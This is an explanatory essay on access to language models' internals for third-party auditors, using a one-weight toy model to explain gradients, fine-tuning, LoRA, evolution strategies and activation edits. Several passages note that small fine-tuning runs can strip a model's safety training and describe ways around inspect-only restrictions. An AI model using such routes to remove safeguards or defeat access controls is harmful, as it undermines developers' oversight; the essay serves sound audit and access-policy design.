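# Access to a model's internals and permission to change its weights

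## What can be inspected in a model, and what can be changed?

A large language model is a program that produces text by doing arithmetic with a very large set of stored numbers. The company that trains the model usually keeps those numbers on its own machines, and everyone else sends it requests over the internet. Some outsiders need more access, such as evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities and researchers who study how models arrive at their answers. They may ask to see the values a model computes while it runs, or to train the model further for a test. A developer can grant either request and refuse the other, but anyone with a copy of a model on their own computer can usually both see those values and train the model.

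Most outside evaluators can neither inspect a model's internals nor change its weights. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. They want auditors to also receive non-public material, including model internals, in proportion to the scope of the audit. The field's usual terms for levels of access leave unclear what such an auditor may then do to the model.

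### A model with one weight

Almost everything that matters here already appears in a model with a single stored number. Call the number w, and let the model multiply its input x by it:

output = w × x

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, or parameter, which training has set to 2. Given an input of 3, the model computes 2 × 3 = 6. This computation is a forward pass, and the 6 is an activation, a value produced by that particular input. An input of 5 would produce an activation of 10, while the weight would still be 2. A real language model has billions of weights arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next, but the same distinction applies. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) describes parameters as the learnt values that determine how the model processes information, and says that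 viewing activations amounts to viewing the specific computations that turn one input into one output.

Now suppose that the right answer for the input 3 is 9. Training needs a measure of how wrong the model's output of 6 is, and a common choice is the square of the difference, (6 − 9)² = 9. A backward pass starts from this error and works out how it would change if each value in the model changed a little. The rate for the output is 2 × (6 − 9) = −6, so a slight rise in the output would lower the error by about six times as much. Because the input is 3, a small increase in w raises the output by three times as much. The rate for the weight, called the gradient of the error with respect to w, is therefore −6 × 3 = −18. The same pass can also give the gradient with respect to the input, −6 × 2 = −12.

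Computing the output, the error and the gradients leaves the model unchanged, so w is still 2. Fine-tuning, the further training of a trained model, begins when someone uses the gradient to change the weight. The simplest rule subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weight. With a multiple of 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18, the output for the input 3 rises to 6.54, and the error falls from 9 to about 6.05. After twenty such steps, w is about 2.98 and the output is about 8.94.

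Training on one example can also change the model's output for other inputs. Once w has gone from 2 to 3, the model gives 9 for the input 3 and 15 for the input 5, instead of 6 and 10. A user could also have obtained the 9 by overwriting the 6 during a single run. This kind of activation editing leaves w at 2, so the next run with the same input produces 6 again. Fine-tuning can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of new weights alongside them, called an adapter, which changes the model's behaviour while it is attached.

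Bucknall and Trager loosely describe gradients as the updates made to parameters during training. Strictly, the gradient in the example is −18, and the update calculated from it is +0.18. They do distinguish the two when they note that a researcher may want to observe gradients "without applying the resulting updates". A party could record and study the −18 without ever changing w. Whether a party that can obtain the gradient can also be kept from applying it is a practical question, and some common definitions of access do not allow for that question.

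### Levels of access

The most familiar definitions borrow their colours from software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give them as follows. With black-box access a user designs inputs, sends them to the system and analyses the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, for instance some activations, or the probabilities from which the model picks its next word. White-box access is full access to the system, and the definition spells out what that includes: weights, activations, gradients "and the ability to fine-tune the model". (They add a separate category, outside-the-box access, for documents, training data and other information about how the developer built and deployed the system.)

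Under this definition, a person who can read every weight, activation and gradient of a model but may not train it does not have white-box access. The paper is not quite consistent. Its introduction describes white-box access as the unrestricted ability to *observe* a system's internal workings, but then lists fine-tuning among the things it enables. Observation alone does not enable fine-tuning. In the one-weight model, someone who can only observe sees that w is 2 but cannot change it. Two parties relying on these two passages could agree to "white-box access" and later discover that one meant to allow only inspection while the other expected to train the model.

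Casper and colleagues also define a level just short of full access, which they call de facto white-box. The user can run arbitrary processes on the system indirectly but cannot copy the parameters. According to the paper's list of testing techniques, this level allows everything that full white-box access allows except copying the parameters. The user can compute gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, attack the model through its internal representations, study its mechanisms, and fine-tune it, which changes its weights. One of the paper's examples of an algorithm with indirect access to a model's parameters is a fine-tuning interface that OpenAI offered for GPT-3.5, which let customers adjust the model without receiving its weights.

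The difference between de facto white-box and white-box access, then, is whether the auditor possesses the model. Casper and colleagues wanted to give auditors access without leaks, since a leaked model could expose the developer's trade secrets and help people who want to misuse it. They had no reason to forbid fine-tuning, which they count among the main benefits of deep access. Training on a few new examples can bring back harmful abilities that the developer had tried to remove, and an auditor would want to know about them. They cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. From the same evidence, a developer could reasonably conclude that outsiders may inspect its model but should not produce such versions of it, even on the developer's own servers.

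This company has in mind inspect-only access, which is permission to read a model's internals and compute with them, but not to change the model. Casper and colleagues have no name for it. Their definitions would make it a form of grey-box access because it is limited. They acknowledge that grey-box access varies in degree, but the term covers both a user who sees a few output probabilities and one who sees every gradient. In the grey-box column of their list of techniques, they treat access to probabilities as the typical case and exclude both gradient-based attacks and the study of mechanisms. Inspect-only access falls between that column and the de facto white-box one.

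Other authors put the boundaries elsewhere, so the colour labels are unreliable even for people who know the literature. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places fine-tuning on custom data in the grey-box level. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat fine-tuning access as a separate tier between black-box access and access to the weights. They define white-box access by what the auditor may view, which includes the weights, training procedure and source code but typically not the training data. In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), grey-box access can mean only that the model's output comes with its probability. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI systems after an incident, differs most from the others. Its grey-box investigator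 has the logs, the instructions given to the model and the records of its actions, but sees none of its internals. The typical case is a business that deploys another company's model.

An evaluator who has been promised grey-box access might therefore be able to train the model, or might get a folder of server logs.

### Separate permissions

Bucknall and Trager studied what access researchers outside the large AI companies need for safety research. They divided access to language models into five categories of permission, without ranking them. *Sampling* covers prompts, outputs and output probabilities. *Fine-tuning* covers further training, whether on labelled examples, with the researcher's own error measure, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. *Inspecting* and *modifying* cover the model's internals, and the fifth category covers training data and other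 information about the model.

Bucknall and Trager define inspecting as the ability to observe a model's internals "without necessarily being able to make modifications to them". It covers parameters, activations and gradients, as well as permission to run custom calculations on them that leave their values unchanged. The standard example is a probe, a small separate model that learns to predict some property from another model's activations, such as whether a statement in the prompt is true. Training a probe involves computing gradients and updating weights, but only the probe's weights change. Bucknall and Trager add that the researcher may not need to see the activation values the probe trains on.

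Modifying is the permission to alter internals while the model runs. Parameters and activations are listed separately under it. One use is ablation, in which a researcher sets part of the model to zero, or to its average value, and observes what happens to the output. Another is path patching, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on a different input. The permission does not depend on inspection, because a researcher can learn something by switching off a component without knowing what values it held.

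With inspect-only access, the developer grants the permissions listed under inspecting but refuses fine-tuning and the modification of parameters. Both refusals are necessary because either permission would let a person change a weight. Fine-tuning would move w from 2 towards 3 through training, and permission to modify parameters would let someone set w to 3 directly.

Bucknall and Trager leave two points for the parties to decide, though their list makes it possible to write the answers down. First, their taxonomy classes activation editing as modifying, so a rule against "modification" would forbid path patching, whereas a rule against changing the weights would allow it. Second, the category concerns changes made during a run, so even a change to a weight may be temporary. For example, a researcher might change a weight from 2 to 0 for one forward pass and then restore it. Whether that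 breaks a no-modification rule depends on whether the rule applies to the model during the run or only afterwards.

They also checked how researchers had used these permissions in 66 papers on AI safety. Thirty-two papers used models that the researchers or their own organisations had built, and 22 used openly available ones. Only six relied on an application programming interface (API), the channel through which software sends requests to a hosted model. None of the 25 papers that tried to explain how models work internally relied on an API alone. This is unsurprising because, according to their catalogue, no API from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google let customers inspect or modify a model's internals in August 2023, though OpenAI did sell supervised fine-tuning for its base GPT-3 models.

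Customers could therefore already pay to have a model changed but not to look inside it, the reverse of inspect-only access. Bucknall and Trager similarly recommended that developers build a research API with supervised fine-tuning as a minimum. They left out inspection and modification of internals because they considered the internals sensitive and the methods for using them immature. They were worried about the spread of dangerous capabilities and the theft of models, and on that view letting outsiders read a model's weights is more dangerous than letting them train the weights remotely.

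### Four combinations

If "change" means a change to the weights (or the addition of an adapter), the two permissions give four cases.

| Arrangement | May inspect internals? | May change the model? | A real case | Level in Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat interface | No | No | ChatGPT | Black-box |
| Fine-tuning service | No | Yes | Google's tuning of its Gemini models | None that fits exactly |
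| Inspect-only arrangement | Yes | No | The National Deep Inference Fabric, in its ordinary use | None; a shade of grey-box |
| Downloadable weights | Yes | Yes | Llama 3.1 | White-box |

Cen and Alur give ChatGPT as their example of black-box access. They compare this access to crash-testing a car, whereas an auditor with the weights could also examine every component.

In a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies examples of inputs with the desired outputs, and the provider does the training. As with the one-weight model, training adjusts Gemini's weights to reduce the difference between predictions and labels, according to Google Cloud. Customers can start these jobs from a web console or through an API, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. Providers can withdraw such services. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations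 that had never used it, and from January 6, 2027, even active customers will be unable to create new jobs. They can keep using models they have already tuned until OpenAI retires the base models.

Working examples of inspect-only access are harder to find. The closest is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American research service that runs outsiders' code on the internals of models it hosts. Researchers can edit activations as well as read them, so NDIF fits this row only under the table's narrow definition of "change".

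Releasing a model's weights for download gives users both access to its internals and permission to change them. With suitable hardware, users can run the model on a machine the developer does not control, examine its internal workings, and train it using the same files. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes two ways customers can tune models such as Meta's Llama 3.1. They can adjust all of the parameters or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that trains far fewer.

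Cen and Alur arrange the forms of access to a trained model in tiers. The order makes sense for someone who holds a copy of the weights, because that person can do everything the lower tiers allow. The order doesn't work for the two middle rows of the table. A customer of a fine-tuning service can change how a model behaves without seeing any of its activations, while someone with inspect-only access can read all the activations but may not change the model's behaviour. Neither has more access than the other, so a developer who approves one of these arrangements has not approved a weaker version of the other.

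## Why does running forward and backward passes usually make fine-tuning possible?

Someone who has downloaded a model can both inspect and train it because the two activities use nearly the same computation. The forward and backward passes account for almost all the computation in each training step. After that, the program only has to subtract a number from each weight and store the result.

### One training step

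The model with one weight is enough to show the whole cycle. Its weight is 2, the input is 3 and the right answer is 9. Halving the squared error used earlier gets rid of a factor of 2 in the gradients:

error = ½ × (output − target)²

With a step size of 0.1, one step of training runs as follows.

1. The forward pass multiplies the weight by the input: 2 × 3 = 6.
2. The error is ½ × (6 − 9)² = 4.5.
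3. The backward pass computes the gradient with respect to the output, 6 − 9 = −3, and multiplies it by the input to get the gradient with respect to the weight, 3 × (−3) = −9.
4. The update subtracts the step size times the gradient from the weight: 2 − 0.1 × (−9) = 2.9.
5. The program stores 2.9 in place of the 2.

For the same input, the model now outputs 2.9 × 3 = 8.7, and the error has fallen from 4.5 to 0.045. A second step would raise the weight to 2.99 and the output to 8.97.

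A researcher who only wants to study the model may carry out steps 1 to 3 thousands of times. Adding steps 4 and 5 turns the study into training and takes very little extra computation. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, counts the multiplications for a layer with N × N weights. The forward pass takes N² for each input, and the backward pass takes 2N², half to compute the gradient for the layer's inputs and half for its weights. The update needs roughly another N², but only once for a whole batch of examples, which may contain many thousands of words.

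Step 3 also contains a rule that holds in much larger models. The gradient of a weight is the activation that goes into it multiplied by the gradient of the output that it feeds, here 3 times −3. Suppose a layer has two inputs with activations 3 and 1, and two outputs with gradients −3 and 2. Its four weights then have the gradients −9, −3, 6 and 2, one for each pairing of an input with an output. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, 8,192 numbers determine the gradients of all 16,777,216 weights. (A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, so the full gradient is the sum of these products over the tokens.)

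If an interface returns a layer's input activations and output gradients, the user can multiply them to get the weight gradients, even if the host removes those from its replies. Whether the user could also work out the weights is a separate question.

### From a gradient to a trained model

A person who has computed the −9 still needs somewhere to put the 2.9. Suppose a host runs the one-weight model on its own server and sends the gradient to an outsider. The outsider can calculate that the weight should rise by 0.9, but the server's weight is still 2, and the next request with the input 3 will again return 6. To fine-tune the model, the outsider needs either a copy they can write to or a service that applies updates for them. Anyone who holds the weights has such a copy. Marking the file read-only does not help, because whoever can read a file can copy it and change the copy. (Some developers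 try to train models so that later fine-tuning works badly, which leaves the copy writable but makes the writing less useful.)

Training also needs a signal, a measure of how good or bad an output is. Without the target of 9, there is no −3 to carry backwards. For a language model, ordinary text supplies a signal, because the model predicts each next token and the error is large if it gave a low probability to the token that came next. Other aims are harder to score. Someone who wanted a model to answer questions to which nobody knows the answer could run both passes, but would have no target to compare its answers with.

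Fine-tuning also requires examples of the desired behaviour to run the passes on, although it may not require many. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine openly available models of 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Each run went through 5,000 examples once. Of 1,008 planned combinations of model, data and settings, 970 ended with a lower error on unseen examples than the original model had. The 38 failures all used the largest step size in the study. The data came from commercial tasks, for which a model drafted each output, an evaluator explained what was wrong, and the draft went back for revision until it passed. Someone with few examples may therefore be able to produce more with a model's help, if they can recognise a good one.

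Lack of compute is the most likely obstacle to fine-tuning a large model. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, typically also stores a gradient and some running averages of past gradients for each weight, often at higher precision. With two averages and four bytes per number, that adds 840 gigabytes. Eight of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 processors have only 640 gigabytes in total. *ChronoLLM* (2025), a project that trains models to write code for physics simulations, puts the requirement for a 70-billion-weight Llama model at more than eight such processors. A laboratory could therefore have enough hardware to run a model forwards and backwards, but too little to train all of its weights.

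### Training a small addition

That laboratory could still use low-rank adaptation, the cheaper method that Google Cloud also offers its customers. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

Here the rank r sets how thin the two matrices are, and the constant α scales the addition. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they have 65,536 weights, or one for every 256 in W. The product BA has the same shape as W and can adjust every entry, but not independently, because each row of BA is a weighted sum of the same eight rows of A. LoRA works to the extent that the changes fine-tuning would make to W are simple enough to write in this form. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) gives this as the hypothesis behind the method.

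The one-weight model can have an adapter too, although with a single weight it saves nothing. Let the effective weight be 2 + b × a. At the start, a = 1 and b = 0, so the adapter has no effect and the output is 6. The gradient with respect to b is the same −9 as before, so a step size of 0.1 takes b to 0.9, the effective weight to 2.9 and the output to 8.7, while the stored weight stays at 2.

LoRA needs the complete forward pass and a backward pass that carries gradients from layer to layer, but it can skip the gradient of W itself. By Thinking Machines' count, this reduces the work for one matrix from 3N² multiplications to 2N² + 6Nr, or from about 50.3 million to 33.8 million for the matrix above. The memory saving matters more, since only the adapter's weights need stored gradients and averages. According to the article, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors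 as producing text with the same model, whereas LoRA needs a set-up only slightly larger than the one for producing text. *ChronoLLM* gives a figure of about four H100s for the 70-billion-weight model. Anyone who can run both passes on a model they hold therefore has nearly all the hardware that LoRA requires.

The results are also close to those of full fine-tuning, though how close is in dispute. Thinking Machines tried ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided that every layer had an adapter, but fell behind when the dataset was too large for the adapter. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 was enough. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information such training provides relative to the adapter's capacity. A run with about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts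 at each yields at most 320,000 right-or-wrong verdicts, while a rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million weights to store that information.

Thinking Machines sells a training service that offers only LoRA, so an independent comparison is useful. O'Neill and colleagues at the company Baseten made 72 comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning, each using the same model, data and batch size for both methods. Full fine-tuning did at least as well in all 72, but LoRA achieved a median of 98 percent of its improvement while training between 3.1 and 12.6 percent as many weights. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) collects some less favourable results. In tests with 10 to 20 repeated runs and separate data for choosing among the trained models, LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. In a 2024 study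 by Biderman and colleagues, LoRA still trailed, even at rank 256, when Llama-2-7B continued its original kind of training on large amounts of text.

LoRA is also harder to tune. Its best step size was about ten times that of full fine-tuning in Thinking Machines' experiments and about 33 times in O'Neill and colleagues', so reusing one method's settings for the other may give a poor result. *ChronoLLM* reports comparable performance from the two methods, but more trial and error with LoRA. LoRA may also need more updates. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), a small Qwen model with a rank-8 adapter reached the last stage of a reasoning curriculum with 0.95 times the computation of full fine-tuning but 1.56 times as many updates, in a single run of each method.

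A company that wants the best possible product may care about the missing 2 percent, but a developer who fears that outsiders will strip out a model's safety training has little reason to care about it. A small number of harmful examples can be enough to remove that training, and LoRA does best on small datasets.

### Training without a backward pass

Releasing a model in software that can only run it forwards does not prevent fine-tuning if the user can write to the weights, because the user can estimate the gradient by changing a weight slightly and measuring how the error changes. In the one-weight model, raising the weight from 2 to 2.1 gives an output of 6.3 and an error of 3.645, and lowering it to 1.9 gives an output of 5.7 and an error of 5.445. The error changes by 3.645 − 5.445 = −1.8 over a distance of 0.2, so these two forward passes give a gradient of −1.8 / 0.2 = −9, the same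 as the backward pass.

Testing each weight separately would take billions of forward passes in a large model. MeZO, which Malladi and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead shifts all the weights at once in a random direction, compares two forward passes, and moves the weights along that direction by an amount that depends on the difference. It needed much less memory than ordinary training. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) says that work of this kind reports performance comparable to full fine-tuning, but *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) says that MeZO did no better than the methods it was compared with.

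Qiu and colleagues themselves use evolution strategies, an older family of methods that tries many random shifts before each update. Their procedure makes 30 altered versions of the model in each round. For each version it adds random noise to every weight, lets the model answer the training problems, scores the answers, and subtracts the same noise again. It then rescales the 30 scores so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, and moves the weights towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly:

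new weights = old weights + α × (1/30) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z₃₀ε₃₀)

Each ε is the noise for one version of the model, each Z is that version's rescaled score, and α is the step size. The program saves the random seed and uses it to regenerate the noise one layer at a time, because storing the noise would take as much memory as the model. Beyond the weights, it needs memory for about one layer.

They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target (for example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950). For comparison, they trained the same models with two standard reinforcement learning methods, both of which use backward passes. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved, with the best reinforcement learning results in the third column.

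| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model but used one fixed set for evolution strategies, so the comparison did not obviously favour their own method. It covered only one kind of puzzle and models of at most 8 billion weights, and it did not include supervised training on worked examples. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) has since extended the comparison with reinforcement learning to mathematics benchmarks.

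Training without the backward pass requires many forward passes. For every update, 30 versions of the model must generate answers, and each token they generate takes one forward pass. Thirty is still few compared with earlier work, which used 10,000 or more versions for models with only a few million weights. Training a model from scratch may be different, since *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* found that it takes large populations of versions and that methods with two forward passes per update are unsuitable for it. But someone who wants to alter the behaviour of a finished model doesn't need to train it from scratch.

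Training with only forward passes can sometimes do what ordinary training cannot. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) aims to make a model's statements about its own knowledge agree with the answers it gives. The score depends on two separate runs: the model answers a question in one and answers a question about that question in the other. Standard training handles the two inputs independently and cannot compute a gradient across them, but evolution strategies can still be used because they need only the score.

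All of these methods change the weights before each trial, so they cannot be used on a hosted model that accepts only inputs. The unclear case is a researcher who may change the weights during a run but must restore them afterwards, which Bucknall and Trager's category of modifying does not rule out. That researcher could run all 30 trials under this rule, calculate the update from the scores, and then apply it temporarily at the start of every run. They would have a fine-tuned model for as long as they kept doing this.

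### Computing the gradient and applying it

On a hosted model, the host can separate the gradient from the update. The training service that Thinking Machines sells, called Tinker, already does so in its design. As Thinking Machines' *Tinker* page explains, customers write the training loop on their own computer, with their own data and error measure, and the company's machines do the heavy computation. The loop consists of requests to those machines, and Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* reference lists them one by one:

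- `forward` runs the model and returns its outputs and the error.
- `forward_backward` also computes the gradients.
- `optim_step` uses the gradients to update the weights.
- `save_state` stores the updated weights under a name.

In the one-weight example, `forward` would return the 6 and `forward_backward` would compute the −9. Both would leave the weight at 2, and only `optim_step` would change it. Tinker uses an update rule called Adam, which rescales each gradient according to its recent size, so with a step size of 0.1 the first step would take the weight to about 2.1 rather than 2.9.

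Tinker lets every customer make all four requests because its purpose is training, and customers can download the weights they have trained. A host with a different purpose could accept `forward_backward` and refuse `optim_step`. Its users could then compute as many gradients as they wanted, but always for the same unchanged model. The host would also have to check the other requests, such as Tinker's `load_state`, which replaces the current weights with a saved set. If a host refused `optim_step` but accepted weights from elsewhere, users could train the model on another machine and load the result.

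Such a service would still not let researchers inspect the model's internals. Tinker lets customers write their own error measure, but that measure receives only the probabilities the model gave to tokens, not its activations. The gradients are for the weights of a LoRA adapter, because Tinker doesn't do full fine-tuning. An interface for outside researchers would have to add access to the internals, which Tinker's customers don't need.

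### Changing a model without understanding it

Those customers can retrain a model with hundreds of billions of weights without looking at any activations. Holding the weights makes less difference to this than one might expect. None of the five steps of training requires anyone to know what the weight of 2 does.

In September 2023, people on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, argued about whether this makes a model a "white box". Nora Belrose had claimed in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that neural networks are white boxes because people have "full read-write access to their internals" and can analyse and manipulate them at essentially no cost. Her main example was the backward pass, which finds the direction in which to change the weights to improve performance on any criterion one specifies. Nobody can do anything similar to a brain. She took this as a reason to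 expect that people can make AI systems behave as intended.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that a trained model resembles a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. He wrote that being able to view the numbers helps, but that researchers spend months on a single project trying to work out what they do. Another commenter, Ben West, pointed out that Belrose was herself head of interpretability, the study of how models work inside, at the research group EleutherAI. Belrose replied that she had meant the compute needed to run a gradient-based optimiser on a network. She thought such optimisation sufficient for "good-enough alignment" and described her own interpretability work as "icing on the cake". Byrnes had no objection to that if she called the model a black box with a second output channel that supplies gradients.

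Further down the thread, a defender of Belrose's view argued that one could fine-tune a network with a trillion weights to do many things, while a terabyte of compiled software would first need a great deal of analysis. The reply was that being easy to change and being easy to understand are almost unrelated. A black box can have knobs on the outside that change what it does. An old thermostat with a broken dial can't be adjusted, yet it takes only half a minute to explain. In December 2023, the forum user So8res took a position between the two in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, writing that having the weights was a reason for hope, but that there was a "huge gap" between having them and understanding them, which research was closing slowly.

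Belrose was right on the narrower question of what it takes to change a model, and later experiments with LoRA and evolution strategies support her. Byrnes's objection matters for what the person who changed the model knows afterwards. A gradient step improves the model on the criterion and examples used to compute the gradient. The step from 2 to 2.9 also changed the output for the input 5, which the gradient of −9 did not indicate. The person who trained the model could find this out by trying the input 5, or by reading the weight and working out its effect on other inputs, which is easy when the model has only one weight.

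## Can a model's behaviour be changed while its weights stay fixed?

Suppose a host runs the one-weight model with a weight of 2 and refuses all updates. A client can still obtain the outputs of a model fine-tuned to a weight of 2.9 by adding 0.9 times the input to each output the host returns. For the input 3, the host returns 6, the client adds 2.7, and the total is 8.7, which equals 2.9 × 3. The totals match the fine-tuned model's outputs on every input, although the stored weight is still 2.

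The client can find the 0.9 by training a multiplier that starts at 0, as with the earlier adapter. But this adapter sits on the client's computer, and the host may not know it exists.

This model has only one layer, so the client can add the 2.7 after the host has finished. But in a model with dozens of layers, most useful edits come partway through the run, so the client needs a way to put the edited activations back into it.

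### Edits that equal a change of weights

A typical layer computes Wx + b, where x holds the incoming activations, W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed vector called the bias. The bias counts among the model's weights, and a layer without one behaves as if its bias were zero. If someone adds the same vector v to the layer's output every time it runs, the result is

(Wx + b) + v = Wx + (b + v)

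which is the original layer with a different bias. Researchers call v a steering vector when they use it to push a model towards some behaviour. One way to find such a vector, used in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), is to average a layer's activations over two sets of responses and take the difference.

Adding a constant cannot imitate a change to W. In the one-weight model, adding 2.7 to every output gives 8.7 for the input 3, but 12.7 for the input 5, where the fine-tuned model gives 14.5. Constants can still achieve a lot in a model with many layers. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust only steering vectors on an image generator with fixed weights. The vectors improved the generator more than conventional reinforcement learning had improved two other versions of it. Language models may respond differently.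 *Label-free steering* (2026) applies the same idea to them, training about 100,000 bias values while the rest of the model stays fixed. Its method needs no answer key, because the model attempts each problem several times and its most common answer serves as the target.

Another common edit removes something from the activations. Some traits and behaviours correspond roughly to a direction in the space of activations, which a vector r of length 1 can represent. To remove that direction from an output c, one measures how far c extends along r and subtracts that much of r:

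c′ = c − (r · c) r

If c = Wx, the same subtraction can take place in the weights beforehand:

Wx − r(rᵀWx) = (W − r rᵀW)x

*Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) gives two ways to remove a direction r from a layer's output, by changing either the output itself or the weights that produce it. The two agree in a small example, where a layer has one input, two outputs and the weights 1 and 2. If the input is 5, the outputs are (5, 10). If r is (0.6, 0.8), the output extends 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 along r, and subtracting 11 × r leaves (−1.6, 1.2). Removing the part of the weights that lies along r changes them from (1, 2) to (−0.32, 0.24), and multiplying these by 5 also gives (−1.6, 1.2).

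Editing one matrix in a language model may not be enough. As *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* explains, the layers pass along a running sum of activations, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice, once from the attention component, which moves information between tokens, and once from the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Keeping r out of the sum entirely requires making the subtraction in every matrix that adds to it, including the one that turns tokens into their initial vectors.

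Multiplying a layer's output by a fixed matrix A has the same effect as replacing its weight matrix W with AW, because A(Wx) = (AW)x. A client of the one-weight model could therefore get the effect of changing the weight from 2 to 2.9 by multiplying each output by 1.45, without knowing the input.

These equalities hold only if the edit applies to every token in every run. A layer uses the same weights for all tokens, so no change to its weights can reproduce an edit to the first few tokens alone.

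### Training something outside a frozen model

One way to change a model's behaviour while its weights stay fixed is to train part of its input. A language model converts each token into a vector called an embedding, and its layers receive only these vectors. A prompt writer can use only the embeddings of tokens in the model's vocabulary. Prompt tuning places a few extra vectors before the text's embeddings and trains them directly, so they can take values that match no token.

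A rough equivalent in the one-weight model is to add a trained number p to the input. The error's gradient with respect to the input is −3 × 2 = −6, so the first step takes p from 0 to 0.6 and the output from 6 to 7.2. Training ends near p = 1.5, where the output is 2 × 4.5 = 9. With the same p, an input of 5 gives 13, whereas a model whose weight has risen to 3 gives 15.

Prefix tuning, which Li and Liang introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), also trains the activations of the extra positions in later layers. In their experiments, trained input embeddings were more powerful than written prompts, and full prefixes were more powerful still. Results improved as prefixes grew to about 200 positions for summarising text, but only to 10 for describing tables in words, then fell slightly.

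Representation fine-tuning, which Wu and colleagues introduced in *ReFT* (2024), edits the activations of the user's own text. Its main version replaces an activation vector h with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R and W are small trained matrices and b is a trained vector, all separate from the model's own weights. The rows of R pick out a few directions, perhaps eight among several thousand. Rh is the position of h along those directions, and Wh + b is the target position learned in training. The formula moves h to the target position and leaves all other directions unchanged. The edits apply only to some tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt.

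ReFT trained 0.031 percent as many values as the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model has weights, and it averaged 80.2 percent across eight tests of commonsense reasoning. LoRA scored 74.7 with about 27 times as many trained values, and prefix tuning scored 64.6. On arithmetic, LoRA led with 46.9, followed by ReFT at 42.6 and prefix tuning at 35.0. Wu and colleagues suggest that an edit to the prompt has less effect on the long answers that arithmetic needs. They took the LoRA and prefix-tuning scores from earlier papers, so small differences mean little.

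Their result on instruction-following matters more to a developer. Using 1,000 examples, they taught Llama-2 7B to follow instructions well enough to win 81.9 percent of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, as judged by GPT-4. Full fine-tuning on the whole dataset, which was 64 times as large, won 80.9 percent. The edits took 18 minutes to train on one processor and filled about a megabyte. The procedure does not require the examples to be harmless.

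In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked where in a layer to edit activations to imitate fine-tuning. They compared a small change to the activations entering the MLP with a small change to the MLP's weights. The two have closely related effects, but an edit to the MLP's input cannot reproduce a change to its last matrix, whereas an edit to the MLP's output can. Editing the output still misses whatever reaches the residual stream by other routes, and in the Llama model they measured, the MLP supplied only 40 to 70 percent of the size of a layer's total output. They therefore edited the residual stream at the end of every layer.

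In tests on four models with 1 to 8 billion weights, this method came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, while training at most 0.04 percent as many values. It beat LoRA on the two smallest models but not on the 4-billion-weight Qwen model, where LoRA did better than full fine-tuning. ReFT scored 2.8 to 10.9 points below full fine-tuning, much worse than in its own paper. Some of the difference between the two papers may be because Adila and colleagues applied ReFT at every layer to match their own method, whereas Wu and colleagues chose the layers by testing.

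Reinforcement learning worked too. A small DeepSeek model went from 10.2 to 84.7 percent on school mathematics problems with trained edits and to 81.5 percent with LoRA. (A jump that large probably includes learning the expected answer format.)

### Petals

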